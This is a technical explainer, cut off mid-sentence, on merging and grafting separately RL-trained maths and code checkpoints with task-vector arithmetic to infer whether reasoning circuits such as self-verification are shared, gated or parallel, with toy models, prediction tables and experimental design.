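# Merging and grafting domain-specific reinforcement-learning checkpoints to test whether reasoning circuits are shared

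## Why merge separately trained models to learn about their circuits

Model merging combines the weights of two or more neural networks into a single network, usually by simple arithmetic and without further training. Engineers mostly use it to put several skills into one model, but researchers can also use it to study how a model reasons. For example, they can train one copy of a language model by reinforcement learning on maths and another on programming, then add both sets of weight changes back to the original. The merged model should behave differently depending on whether the two training runs altered the same circuits or separate ones, so its scores on maths and code give some evidence about which happened.

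The base checkpoint is the model the experiment starts from, and it may already have been fine-tuned on worked demonstrations. A domain expert is a copy of the base checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning on a single domain. The merged model is the base checkpoint plus the weight changes of two or more experts.

### How the experts learn

Both experts were trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for turning pretrained open models into useful assistants. Earlier training usually scored a model's answers with a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces that reward model with a function that checks the answer, for example by comparing final numbers on a maths problem or running unit tests on a programming problem.

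A common way to turn those checks into weight changes is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It runs as follows.

1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of answers from it, say sixteen.
2. Score each answer: 1 if it passes the check, 0 if it fails.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each answer's score. The difference is the answer's advantage.
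4. Adjust the weights so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely, and every token of an answer with a negative advantage less likely.

If four of the sixteen answers pass, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, which here would give about +1.73 and −0.58. (It also took its scores from a learned reward model, so the first use of GRPO was not RLVR in the strict sense.)

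When all sixteen answers pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes no reward signal, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) singles out. Training therefore works mostly on problems the model already solves some of the time. This makes it likely, though not certain, that RLVR mostly adjusts machinery the base checkpoint already has and builds little that is new. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from another problem, that automatic checkers reject some correct answers and accept some incorrect ones. A maths expert has learned whatever its checker rewarded, so if the checker required strict formatting, some of the weight changes are about formatting.

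### What a circuit is

A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together carry out an identifiable computation. In a language model, the components are mainly attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which transform the information at each position.

Checking a result is a good example, because researchers have partly worked out how a model that went through this kind of training does it. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on a number game called CountDown. The model might be given 20, 14 and 40 and have to combine them by arithmetic to reach 28. After training, it writes out successive attempts and marks each as working or not. They found that 33 of the model's 576 attention heads attend to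 the target number in the prompt when an attempt has reached it. These heads activate weights in later layers that promote words such as "success". Switching off three of the heads, all in the same layer, broke the check almost every time, so that the model reached the right answer, marked it wrong and kept trying.

They do not claim to have the whole circuit, and different settings of their search turned up different small sets of heads that also disabled the check. It is generally hard to say where a circuit stops. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of how Mistral-7B solves small logic problems, identified four families of attention heads, but the answer also depends on low-level work by many other parts, such as storing information at full stops. The study therefore defines the circuit narrowly, counting only parts that respond to the particular question and strongly influence the correct answer.

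Backtracking, where a model drops one line of reasoning and tries another (often after writing "Wait"), shows by contrast that a model can have an ingredient of a reasoning circuit and not use it. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary pretrained model. When they added it to the activations of a reasoning model made from Llama-3.1-8B, the reasoning model backtracked more. Adding it to Llama-3.1-8B itself produced no backtracking. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations was similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical directions). So the representation existed before the reasoning training, which changed how the rest of the network used it. This result comes from one reasoning model, which learned by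 imitating the output of a stronger one, not by reinforcement learning. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since backtracking sometimes occurs without it.

### Three hypotheses about two checkers

The maths expert might detect that 17 × 6 is not 112, and the code expert might detect that a loop over `range(1, n)` skips the first item of a list. Because both experts were trained from the same base checkpoint, each head in one has a counterpart at the same place in the other, so it makes sense to ask whether the same components detect both errors.

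- **Shared.** One mechanism compares what the text contains with what it ought to contain. Equations and program lines both pass through it.
- **Gated.** There is again one comparison mechanism, but it does not run by default. Components that respond to equations switch it on in maths, and other components, which respond to program syntax, switch it on in code.
- **Parallel.** There are two mechanisms. The one that compares products has no part in catching the bad loop, and the one that catches the loop could vanish without harm to arithmetic.

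Models may use separate circuits to check answers on different kinds of tasks. CountDown puts the target number in the prompt, so an attention head can look it up. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that many tasks provide no such target and probably require checking against general knowledge. They speculate that similar mechanisms handle both cases, but they did not show this.

Whether a circuit counts as shared or gated depends partly on where its boundary is drawn. Even a fully shared checker needs domain-specific components upstream, because digits and indentation have little in common as input. Someone who counts those components as part of the circuit will call the same model gated. The answer can also differ between reasoning skills. A model could use the same circuit to backtrack in every domain but separate circuits to check maths and code.

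The difference matters in practice. One motive Lee and colleagues give for their work is to monitor a model's hidden states, because its written reasoning may not reflect what it computes. A monitor built on the maths checker would work on code only if the model uses the same checker there.

### Task vectors and their addition

A task vector is the expert's weights minus the base checkpoint's weights, one difference per weight. To merge, one multiplies each task vector by a number, the merge coefficient, and adds the results to the base checkpoint:

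merged = base + λ₁ × (maths expert − base) + λ₂ × (code expert − base)

Real models have billions of weights. With two, the whole calculation fits in a table.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Maths expert | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Code expert | 0.52 | −0.24 |
| Maths task vector | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| Code task vector | +0.02 | −0.04 |
| Merged, both coefficients 1 | 0.55 | −0.23 |
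| Merged, both coefficients 0.5 | 0.525 | −0.215 |

Both runs raised the first weight, so merging them at full strength raises it more than either run did alone. The runs moved the second weight in opposite directions, so those changes partly cancel. With coefficients of 0.5, the merged model is the average of the two experts.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced this arithmetic before the term RLVR existed. It defined the task vector and tested it largely on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, fine-tuned separately on eight image-recognition tasks. Adding the vectors of two tasks gave a single model that kept on average 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and adding all eight kept 91.2%. Subtracting the task vector of a language model fine-tuned on toxic comments cut toxic output from 4.8% to 0.8%. All of these experiments used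 models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

Ilharco and colleagues also noticed that vectors from different tasks were close to perpendicular, and speculated that this is why they add with so little interference. The largest exceptions were pairs of related tasks. For example, three of the eight tasks involve reading digits, and their vectors resembled one another more than most. That related tasks produced similar changes in the weights suggests that merges could provide evidence about mechanisms, but the study didn't examine which components read the digits. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) later attributed the success of addition to what they call weight disentanglement, roughly the property that each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task.

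Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, applied the subtraction to reinforcement learning. They took a model trained with GRPO, subtracted a counterpart given only supervised fine-tuning on the same data, and added the difference to a general assistant model. A vector from maths training raised the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, by 1.8 points, and a vector from code training raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 2.1 points. These gains are weak evidence of shared circuits, because each figure comes from a single run and 1.8 points on HumanEval is only about three problems out of 164. Zbeeb and colleagues also observe that the vector made the format of answers more orderly, which could help in both domains without any common reasoning circuit.

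Merging RLVR experts has since become an ordinary engineering option. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained five domain experts from each of two base checkpoints, then merged each set of five by adding their task vectors, to get one model with all the skills. No published experiment seems to have merged such experts specifically to decide between shared, gated and parallel circuits.

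### From combined changes to common mechanisms

Merging lets us infer where two changes act from how they combine. In the checker example, suppose the base checkpoint is limited by a weak signal from its checking heads to its later layers, and maths training strengthens that signal. If code training strengthened the same connection, the merged model gets both increases there. Either increase alone may have been enough to make checking reliable, in which case the second adds nothing, or the two together may be too much, so that the model starts to flag correct steps as errors. If code training instead strengthened a different checker that plays no part in arithmetic, the merged model gets one increase in each place, and its maths score should be about what the maths task vector achieves by itself.

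A combined effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects is thus evidence that the two changes interact somewhere in the computation, but it doesn't show where. The interaction could be unrelated to checking. For example, both experts might have learned to write longer answers, and the merged model might write answers so long that it hits the length limit before finishing.

A more basic limit of this inference is that it only concerns changes to weights. A task vector is the expert's weights minus the base model's, so its entry is zero for any weight that training left alone. If the toy model had a third weight of 0.80 that both domains depended on for checking, and neither run changed it, that weight would be 0.80 in the base checkpoint, in both experts and in every merge of them. The domains would share that circuit, but both task vectors would be zero there. Merging gives direct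 evidence only about whether two training runs made a shared change to a circuit, which is a separate question from whether the two domains share one.

Merging may well miss much of the machinery that the two checkpoints share. When Lee and colleagues showed the base checkpoint of their CountDown model five worked examples, it could also play the game. Switching off its target-reading heads disrupted its checking too, although the three heads that were decisive after training mattered less. They guess that reinforcement learning strengthened a checker that already existed. Ward and colleagues' backtracking result also suggests this. If most reasoning machinery predates both runs, a maths run and a code run might each change only how readily an existing, shared checker switches on in their own domain. Their task vectors would then look unrelated, so a merge may fail to distinguish the gated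 hypothesis from the parallel one.

Overlap in weights also doesn't always match overlap in circuits. One weight can serve several computations, so two runs may change the same weights for unrelated reasons. Two runs may also strengthen different heads of a single circuit, which Lee and colleagues' alternative sets of heads suggest is possible. The two vectors would then hardly overlap, even though their effects would converge downstream.

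A clear interaction that more mundane explanations can't account for is therefore decent support for a shared mechanism, but the lack of one is much weaker support for separate circuits. In the larger of the two models that Wu and colleagues trained, reinforcement learning on maths left the score on one set of programming problems unchanged at 43.0%. Separate circuits would explain that, but so would a shared checker that the maths training didn't change, or one that was already good enough for those problems.

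### The steps of the test

1. Choose one base checkpoint, train a maths expert and a code expert from it, and confirm that each has improved in its own domain.
2. Subtract the base checkpoint from each expert. Compare the two task vectors for size, for direction and for which weights they move.
3. Score the base checkpoint on maths and on code. Do the same with each task vector added alone, at the coefficient it will have in the merge.
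4. Add both task vectors together and score the merged model on the same problems.
5. Compare the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. Run the same comparison on control merges, for instance of two maths experts from separate training runs, whose changes ought to overlap if any do.
6. Where an interaction appears, narrow it down by grafting, which means transplanting only some of one expert's weights (a few layers, say) into another model.
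7. Switch off candidate components inside the merged model and see whether checking fails in maths, in code or in both. This step can reach a shared circuit that neither run altered, because its heads are still there to switch off even though both task vectors are zero at that point.

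## What shared, gated and parallel circuits predict for a merged model

Each hypothesis makes predictions about four scores on one set of maths problems: those of the base checkpoint alone, with the maths task vector added, with the code task vector added, and with both added. If u and v are the maths and code task vectors, and a and b are their merge coefficients, the merged model's score is S(au + bv) and the base checkpoint's is S(0). Three differences between these scores matter.

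- own gain = S(au) − S(0)
- transfer = S(bv) − S(0)
- interaction = S(au + bv) − S(au) − S(bv) + S(0)

They add up to the merged model's whole gain:

S(au + bv) − S(0) = own gain + transfer + interaction

This is an exact identity, as Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?*, and it needs no assumption about how the model works.

When both coefficients are 1, the own gain is the maths expert's full gain, so retention equals 1 + (transfer + interaction) / own gain and adds no information beyond those three numbers. At lower coefficients, retention also falls because the merge contains only part of the maths task vector. If gains grow in proportion to the coefficient, a merge with both coefficients at 0.5 retains 50% of the maths expert's gain even when the two vectors don't affect each other.

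The identity also implies that interference occurs whenever transfer plus interaction is negative, even if the interaction is zero. Ji and colleagues give an example with two weights, x and y, that start at zero. The score on the first task is x − 2y and the score on the second is y − 2x. One expert raises x by a small amount ε and the other raises y by ε, so each gains ε on its own task. The model with both changes scores −ε on both tasks, below the base model's score of 0. The interaction is exactly zero, so all the interference comes from the harm each expert's change does to the other's task.

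The same definitions apply to code problems with u and v swapped. The two domains can give different results, so both need scoring.

### The second-order expansion

For a small weight change w, the score is approximately

S(w) ≈ S(0) + gᵀw + ½ wᵀHw

Here g is the gradient, which lists how steeply the score rises along each weight. H is the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its entry for a pair of weights is the amount by which the slope along one changes as the other moves. Putting au + bv in place of w gives

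S(au + bv) ≈ S(0) + a gᵀu + b gᵀv + ½a² uᵀHu + ½b² vᵀHv + ab uᵀHv

The expansion of S(au) contains the terms in u alone, and the expansion of S(bv) contains the terms in v alone. Subtracting both and adding S(0) back leaves only the last term:

interaction ≈ ab uᵀHv

Halving both coefficients therefore cuts the interaction to about a quarter.

uᵀHv sums, over every pair of weights, the product of the maths run's change to the first weight, the code run's change to the second, and the curvature that links them. The two weights can be in different layers, so two runs that changed no weight in common can still interact. The same arithmetic works for larger pieces of a task vector. *AdaRank* (2025), for instance, splits task vectors into singular components (simple patterns that sum to the whole change) and examines how the loss responds to adding two of them.

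Unless the curvature is equal in every direction, the angle between u and v doesn't determine whether the two changes interact. Suppose the score is x × y, the maths run raises only x, by 1, and the code run raises only y, by 1. The vectors are perpendicular and the interaction is 1. If the score is x + y, the interaction is zero for any two vectors, even identical ones. Ji and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the maximum curvature times the lengths of the two changes, but this limit doesn't depend on the angle between them.

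Evidence from trained models also indicates that the angle between task vectors is a poor guide to shared skills. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. One copy trained only on the easiest tasks and the other only on tasks of medium difficulty. The two runs presumably needed much the same skills, yet the cosine between their task vectors was only 0.06 to 0.10. McClendon also describes conflicting findings on whether the cosine predicts how well models merge. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that raising the cosine while holding each expert's own performance fixed made the merged model collapse, whereas Marczak and colleagues (2025) found only a weak correlation. Both results are consistent with the formula, since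 a common component does harm along directions of high curvature and may have no effect elsewhere.

The angle is probably more informative about transfer, whose leading term is b gᵀv. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction if the model stays near its starting point. That direction is the average gradient of the base checkpoint's successful answers, which is also the direction in which the expected score rises fastest. If u points roughly along g as a result, then gᵀv is roughly proportional to uᵀv, and a code vector at a small angle to the maths vector should help with maths. The link is loose because the usual optimiser rescales the step for each weight separately.

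### How far to trust the expansion

The expansion assumes a smooth score. Accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, jumps when a small weight change flips a token. The argument applies more directly to the probability that a sampled answer passes the check, which is smooth. For smooth scores, Ji and colleagues also derive an exact version, in which the interaction equals the average of ab uᵀHv over the parallelogram whose corners are the four models. Second-order error therefore comes only from changes in curvature between the base checkpoint and the merged model.

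In practice a quadratic can fit well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, merged image classifiers at various coefficients and fitted a quadratic in those coefficients to each task's score. The fit reached an R² of 0.953 with two tasks and 30 merges, and 0.868 with eight tasks. They never computed a Hessian, but the fitted weight on the product of the two coefficients estimates uᵀHv.

Those classifiers had ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues found that most weights move in nearly straight lines during training (R² above 0.7, against about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same model), and that the log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of answers also change almost linearly. This suggests that the output curves little along each run's own path, but it is not direct evidence about uᵀHv. For example, the score x × y is linear along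 each axis and curves only when both weights move.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Path Not Taken* that RLVR tends to avoid a model's principal weights, the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of each weight matrix. They use these weights as a proxy for directions of high curvature because measuring curvature directly in a reasoning model takes too much computation. If the proxy is good, H is small wherever RLVR changes the weights, and almost any two RLVR experts would merge with little interaction. Near-additivity would then be a property of the training method and only weak evidence that the circuits are parallel.

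### Weight disentanglement as the parallel prediction

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' definition of weight disentanglement turns the parallel hypothesis into an equation. Let f(x; weights) be the model's output on input x. For two domains the definition requires that

f(x; base + au + bv) = g₁(x; au) + g₂(x; bv) + g₀(x)

where g₁ is zero on every input outside maths, g₂ is zero on every input outside code, and g₀ is zero on every input inside either. Now take x to be a maths problem. The last two terms vanish and leave

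f(x; base + au + bv) = g₁(x; au)

The right-hand side doesn't contain b, so the output is the same for every b, including b = 0. The merged model therefore answers maths problems exactly as it would with the maths vector alone, which rules out interference. Setting a = 0 shows that the code vector alone doesn't change the base checkpoint's maths answers, so transfer is zero. Because v has no effect on maths answers either alone or when added to u, the interaction is also zero. Two circuits in separate weights, each improved by its own run, would behave this way.

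The definition is stricter than additivity, because the code vector could still help with maths if the interaction were zero. It also applies to the output on each problem, so a merged model that solved ten new problems but failed ten it used to solve would not meet it, even with an unchanged score. The definition doesn't require the model to be good at anything, or its output to be linear in the weights. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced a CLIP image model with its linear approximation, the accuracy of an eight-task merge fell from 71.4% to 57.1%, so the merge had relied on nonlinear effects.

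They measured error as how often the merged model's prediction differed from the prediction with only the relevant task vector applied. In CLIP, the error was small near the base weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1, so two experts can look disentangled at some coefficients and not at others. Disentanglement was absent in randomly initialised networks, which suggests that pre-training creates it.

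Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, give a condition that guarantees disentanglement. A feature counts as relevant to a task if changing its activation would change the output on that task's inputs. They prove that if two tasks have no relevant features in common, and the output changes linearly with the weights, the task vectors are disentangled. If the tasks do have features in common, the guarantee lapses, and one task's vector will probably affect the other task. (Liu and colleagues call this effect interference. Under their linear assumption the interaction on outputs is always zero, so what they describe is transfer.)

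Their theorem states that separate features imply disentanglement. A test based on merging needs the converse, that a disentangled pair has separate circuits. This does not follow, because a gated circuit can also satisfy the definition of disentanglement perfectly.

### A toy model of gates and machinery

Suppose a circuit's contribution to the score on a domain is

gate × machinery

The machinery is how well the common mechanism works, such as how reliably a checker compares a result with what it should be. The gate is how strongly the domain switches that mechanism on. All numbers here are invented for illustration. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) is a precedent for this form. It analyzes networks in which the signal along each connection is a gate times a weight. In one of its examples, each domain has its own input pathway, gates open only the relevant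 pathway, and signals from every domain pass through the same hidden layer.

In the gated case, we assume each gate starts at 0.5 and the machinery at 2, so each domain starts at 1. The parallel case has a separate circuit for each domain, and the ungated shared cases have one circuit for both domains. All of these circuits start at 1. The table gives maths scores when both coefficients are 1.

| What the two runs change | Base | Maths vector | Code vector | Both | Transfer | Interaction |
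|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel: each adds 1 to its own circuit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated: each opens its own gate to 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gated: each opens its own gate to 1 and adds 1 to the machinery | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gated: maths run opens its gate to 1, code run adds 1 to the machinery | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Gated: each adds 1 to the machinery only | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | +0.5 | 0 |
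| Shared: each adds 1, no ceiling | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 0 |
| Shared: each adds 1, ceiling of 2.2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | +1 | −0.8 |

The top two rows give the same predictions. If training only opens gates, the code run changes nothing that maths problems use, so transfer is zero and the merged model keeps both gains in full. Changing the merge coefficients doesn't distinguish the two cases either. With both coefficients at 0.5, for example, each row gives a merged score of 1.5. Telling them apart requires grafting selected weights or examining the merged model's internals.

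When each run also improves the common machinery, the maths vector alone gives 1 × 3 = 3. The code vector alone gives 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, because the maths gate is still only half open. Both together give 1 × 4 = 4, so the interaction is 4 − 3 − 1.5 + 1 = +0.5. Retention is 150%, because the merged model gains 3 and the maths expert gained 2.

The +0.5 comes from the cross term between the gate and the machinery, the only nonzero term in the Hessian of gate × machinery. Its value is 1. The maths run moved the maths gate by 0.5 and the code run moved the machinery by 1, so the interaction is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Both runs also improved the same machinery, but those improvements sum, so they appear as transfer and add nothing to the interaction. The interaction therefore disappears when neither run changes the gates, even though every change is then to a shared mechanism.

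If the maths run only opens its gate and the code run only improves the machinery, the interaction is still +0.5, but the task vectors are perpendicular, whereas their cosine is 0.8 when each run does both. In the perpendicular case, the interaction appears only on maths problems. Code problems score 1 at base, 1 with the maths vector, 1.5 with the code vector and 1.5 with both.

A gate would be easiest to identify if it were fully closed at the start. Suppose the maths run raises the maths gate from 0 to 1, and the code run raises the machinery from 2 to 3. The contribution to maths is then 0 at base, 2 with the maths vector, 0 with the code vector and 3 with both. Transfer is zero and the interaction is +1, a combination that neither a simple shared circuit nor two parallel ones would produce. This pattern may be rare in RLVR. GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem that every sampled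 answer fails, so a closed gate could open only if the base checkpoint sometimes solved maths problems another way, or sometimes opened the gate slightly by chance.

It is an open question which gated case is most likely after separate training runs. In Saxe and colleagues' routing example, the common hidden layer learns faster than the domain-specific layers because examples from every domain pass through it. With M domains, its weights change √M times as much. When an expert trains on one domain, M is 1 and the common layer has no such advantage, so there is no similar reason to expect a maths run to change the common machinery more than the gate. The comparison is loose, because their networks start from small random weights and have gates that training doesn't alter. Ward and colleagues' backtracking result fits a change in gating better than a change in machinery.

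### Shared circuits and redundancy

In the last row of the table, each run raises the shared circuit from 1 to 2. Together they would raise it to 3, but the ceiling limits it to 2.2, so the interaction is 2.2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −0.8. The vectors are redundant, meaning that each helps with maths by itself but adds little once the other is in place.

The interaction here comes entirely from the ceiling. Without it, the same shared circuit gives a score of 3, an interaction of zero and a retention of 200%, so additivity isn't evidence against sharing. The expansion at the base checkpoint would also miss the redundancy, because the score rises in a straight line until it reaches the ceiling, so its curvature at the base checkpoint is zero.

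A shared circuit can also produce a positive interaction. For example, checking might take two steps, noticing a mismatch and acting on it, with the circuit's contribution equal to the product of their strengths. If the maths run doubles the first and the code run doubles the second, the contribution is 1 in the base model, 2 after either run alone and 4 in the merged model, which is an interaction of +1. This circuit differs from a gated one because the code vector helps maths as much as it helps code. In the gated case where both runs open a gate and improve the machinery, the code vector raises code by 2 and maths by only 0.5. Real maths and code benchmarks have different scales, so only a large gap between the two gains would be strong evidence of gating.

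Scoring also creates ceilings. Accuracy can't exceed 100% or fall below zero, and for bounded scores Li and colleagues pass their quadratic through an S-shaped curve. The sign of the interaction can depend only on where the base checkpoint sits on such a curve. Suppose each task vector multiplies the odds of a correct maths answer by nine.

- From a base of 50%, each vector alone gives 90% and both give about 99%, an interaction of about −31 points.
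- From a base of 10%, each gives 50% and both give 90%, an interaction of zero.
- From a base of about 1%, each gives 10% and both give 50%, an interaction of about +31 points.

The mechanism is the same each time, and only the difficulty of the problems changes. This can't happen when transfer is zero on every problem, because the code vector then has no effect for the curve to distort.

There is another reason to expect redundancy from experts trained for a long time. Suppose the score is quadratic and the maths expert sits at its peak. The slope at the base checkpoint is then g = −Hu, and the leading term of transfer, b gᵀv, becomes −b uᵀHv. The interaction, ab uᵀHv, is the same quantity with the opposite sign, scaled by a, so a code vector that leads towards the maths expert's peak will help by itself and be partly redundant in a merge. *DisTaC* (2025) expands the loss similarly and notes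 that the cross term can have either sign. *Model Merging on Loss Landscape* (2026) also relies on the gradient vanishing at each expert. RLVR experts may not meet that condition, since the steady drift Wang and colleagues observed suggests that many runs stop while the weights are still moving, well short of a peak.

### Why interference is hard to interpret

Interference looks like the most dramatic outcome, and it is tempting to read it as two domains fighting over one circuit. It is actually the least diagnostic of the possible results. Take a single weight w that starts at 0, with these scores:

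maths = 2 − ¼(w − 1)²

code = 2 − ¼(w + 1)²

The maths run moves w to 1, the code run moves it to −1, and the merge puts it back at 0. The maths score is 1.75 at base, 2 with the maths vector, 1 with the code vector and 1.75 with both. Retention is zero and transfer is −0.75, so interference is severe even though the interaction is +0.5.

The parameter w could be the strictness of one shared checker, which maths training raised and code training lowered. It could also be a weight used by two unrelated circuits, one of which works better when w is high and the other when w is low. Both cases give the same equations, so no merge, at any pair of coefficients, could distinguish a shared circuit pulled in opposite directions from separate circuits that use the same weights.

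Interference is also common between tasks with no obvious need for a shared circuit. In *Learning Not to Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) took eight image-recognition experts and added the task vectors of seven, at full strength, to the expert for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Accuracy on SVHN fell from 97.6% to 41.0%. They then adapted each of the seven to keep its predictions on its own task but match the original pretrained model on inputs from the other tasks. With the adapted vectors added instead, accuracy was 94.9%. Most of the damage therefore came from side effects that the experts didn't need for their own tasks. Some effects on other tasks remained after adaptation, particularly between SVHN and MNIST, which both involve reading digits. These remaining effects are more likely to reflect a shared mechanism than the original drop in accuracy is.

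Experts can interfere when merged even if they were made without training. Ji and colleagues made theirs by sampling 5,000 random perturbations of a model's weights and keeping those that happened to do well on a task. When they averaged the best expert for one task with the best for another, the merged model scored below the base model on at least one of the two tasks in 57.9% of 525 cases. These drops can't be the result of training the experts in ways that changed their circuits. Some are due to bad luck in selection, since a perturbation that does well on 200 examples may do worse on new ones.

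Interference is more informative when either vector alone raises the score but adding both lowers it again, which suggests that both runs pushed the same quantity in the same direction. Suppose a checker's sensitivity starts at 0, each run adds 1, and the maths score is 2 − (sensitivity − 1)², which is highest at a sensitivity of 1. Either vector alone raises the score from 1 to 2, but adding both overshoots the best sensitivity and returns the score to 1. Halving both coefficients then restores the score to 2, whereas in the tug-of-war over w it has no effect because w stays at 0. The shared quantity may still be something other than a reasoning circuit, such as answer length.

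### The predictions side by side

The table describes results on maths problems with both coefficients at 1, and assumes the maths vector alone improves the maths score. An equals sign marks every cell with an outcome that at least one other hypothesis also predicts. "Not expected" means the hypothesis gives no reason for the outcome, although luck or a change outside the circuits, such as tidier answers, could still produce it.

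| Transfer | Retention | Interaction | Shared | Gated | Parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 100% | Zero | = Neither run changes the common circuit; each improves only parts specific to its domain | = Each run changes only its own gate | = Each run changes only its own circuit |
| Zero | Above 100% | Positive | Not expected | Maths gate starts closed; code run improves the machinery | Not expected |
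| Positive | Above 100% | Positive | = The runs improve different steps of one circuit, or the base score is near zero | = Maths run opens its gate; code run improves the machinery | Not expected |
| Positive | Above 100% | Zero | = Both runs improve the circuit, with no ceiling in reach | = Both runs improve the machinery and leave the gates alone | Not expected |
| Positive | 100% or above | Negative | = Both runs improve the circuit and it reaches a ceiling | = Both runs improve the machinery and it reaches a ceiling | Not expected |
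| Positive | Below 100% | Negative | = Both runs push the circuit past its best setting | = Both runs push the machinery past its best setting | Not expected |
| Zero or negative | Below 100% | Any sign | = The runs pull the circuit in opposite directions | = The runs pull the machinery in opposite directions | = Separate circuits collide in the same weights |

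## Training or choosing the checkpoints

The test needs more models than the two experts being merged. A merged model's maths score is hard to interpret without knowing what score the same procedure gives for two experts that learned the same thing. The simplest way to find out is to train each expert twice.

A second maths run uses the same problems and settings as the first but a different random seed, which changes the order of the problems and the answers the model samples. If any two experts alter the same circuits, these two should, so their merge is the reference for how a merge behaves in this model when circuits are shared. Two experts per domain make two same-domain pairs and four maths–code pairs, and comparing them gives some idea of how much results vary between runs.

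A maths–maths pair is an imperfect reference because two maths experts share formatting habits and answer length as well as reasoning circuits. A maths–code pair could therefore behave like a maths–maths pair because of similar formatting or answer length rather than shared circuits. And if even the two maths experts look unrelated, we can't learn much about maths and code from the merge.

The test also needs a joint model, trained on the pooled maths and code problems, to show whether one set of weights can keep both gains. If the joint model keeps them and the merged model doesn't, the loss probably comes from adding the vectors rather than from a conflict between the domains. Every run should save intermediate checkpoints, because the result may depend on when training stopped.

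### Why the experts need a common recipe

Many maths and code models are already public, but the first problem in merging models from different groups is the base checkpoint, the one from which reinforcement learning started. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *To Mix or To Merge*, trained experts in maths, coding, science, instruction following and tool use, all starting from a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that the team had first fine-tuned on 14 million examples. Subtracting the original Qwen3-4B-Base from two of these experts by mistake would give the task vectors s + u and s + v, where s is the change from fine-tuning and u and v are the changes from reinforcement learning. The vectors would look alike because both contain s, and a merge at full strength would add s twice. If two experts started from different checkpoints, no choice of base removes the problem.

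The second problem is that the rest of the training recipe can differ. Wu and colleagues, whose merges of RLVR experts are discussed above, also trained experts in these five domains, but with different settings.

| | *To Mix or To Merge* | Wu and colleagues, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B-Base, then fine-tuned | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Training steps | 400 | 300 |
| Problems per step × answers per problem | 128 × 16 | 128 × 16 |
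| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,000 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Maths problems | 22,056 | 38,131 |
| Coding problems | 19,169 | 19,169 |

These differences can substantially change the cross-domain results. Both teams trained an instruction-following expert on what appears to be the same set of 16,575 prompts, and their starting models had similar scores on AIME 2025, a maths competition with 30 problems. This training raised the AIME score from 51.3% to 60.5% in *To Mix or To Merge*, but barely changed it for Wu and colleagues, from 49.1% to 48.9%. Transfer therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the pair of domains, and merging one team's maths expert with the other's code expert would mix the effects of recipe and domain.

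Experts from a single study aren't perfectly matched either. Wu and colleagues removed the easier maths problems but used the coding problems as supplied, so their maths and code experts differ in difficulty as well as subject. It would be better to filter both sets by how often the base checkpoint solves each problem, since a model trained with GRPO learns only from problems it solves on some attempts and fails on others. The checkers can't match exactly, because the maths checker compares final answers and the code checker runs unit tests.

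### Full fine-tuning or adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small adapter beside each chosen weight matrix. The adapter is a pair of thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to the frozen matrix. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so there are far fewer numbers to train.

LoRA adapters are a poor choice if the test compares support, the set of weights that training changed. The LoRA update, BA, is usually nonzero in every position of a matrix that has an adapter, and matrices without one don't change at all. Two experts with adapters on the same matrices will therefore change almost exactly the same weights, whatever they learned, unless the threshold for counting a change is high. In full fine-tuning, training determines which weights change. The directions of the weight changes are still worth comparing for adapters.

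Merging adapters also has a trap. The correct merge adds the products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Some software adds the factors first, which gives

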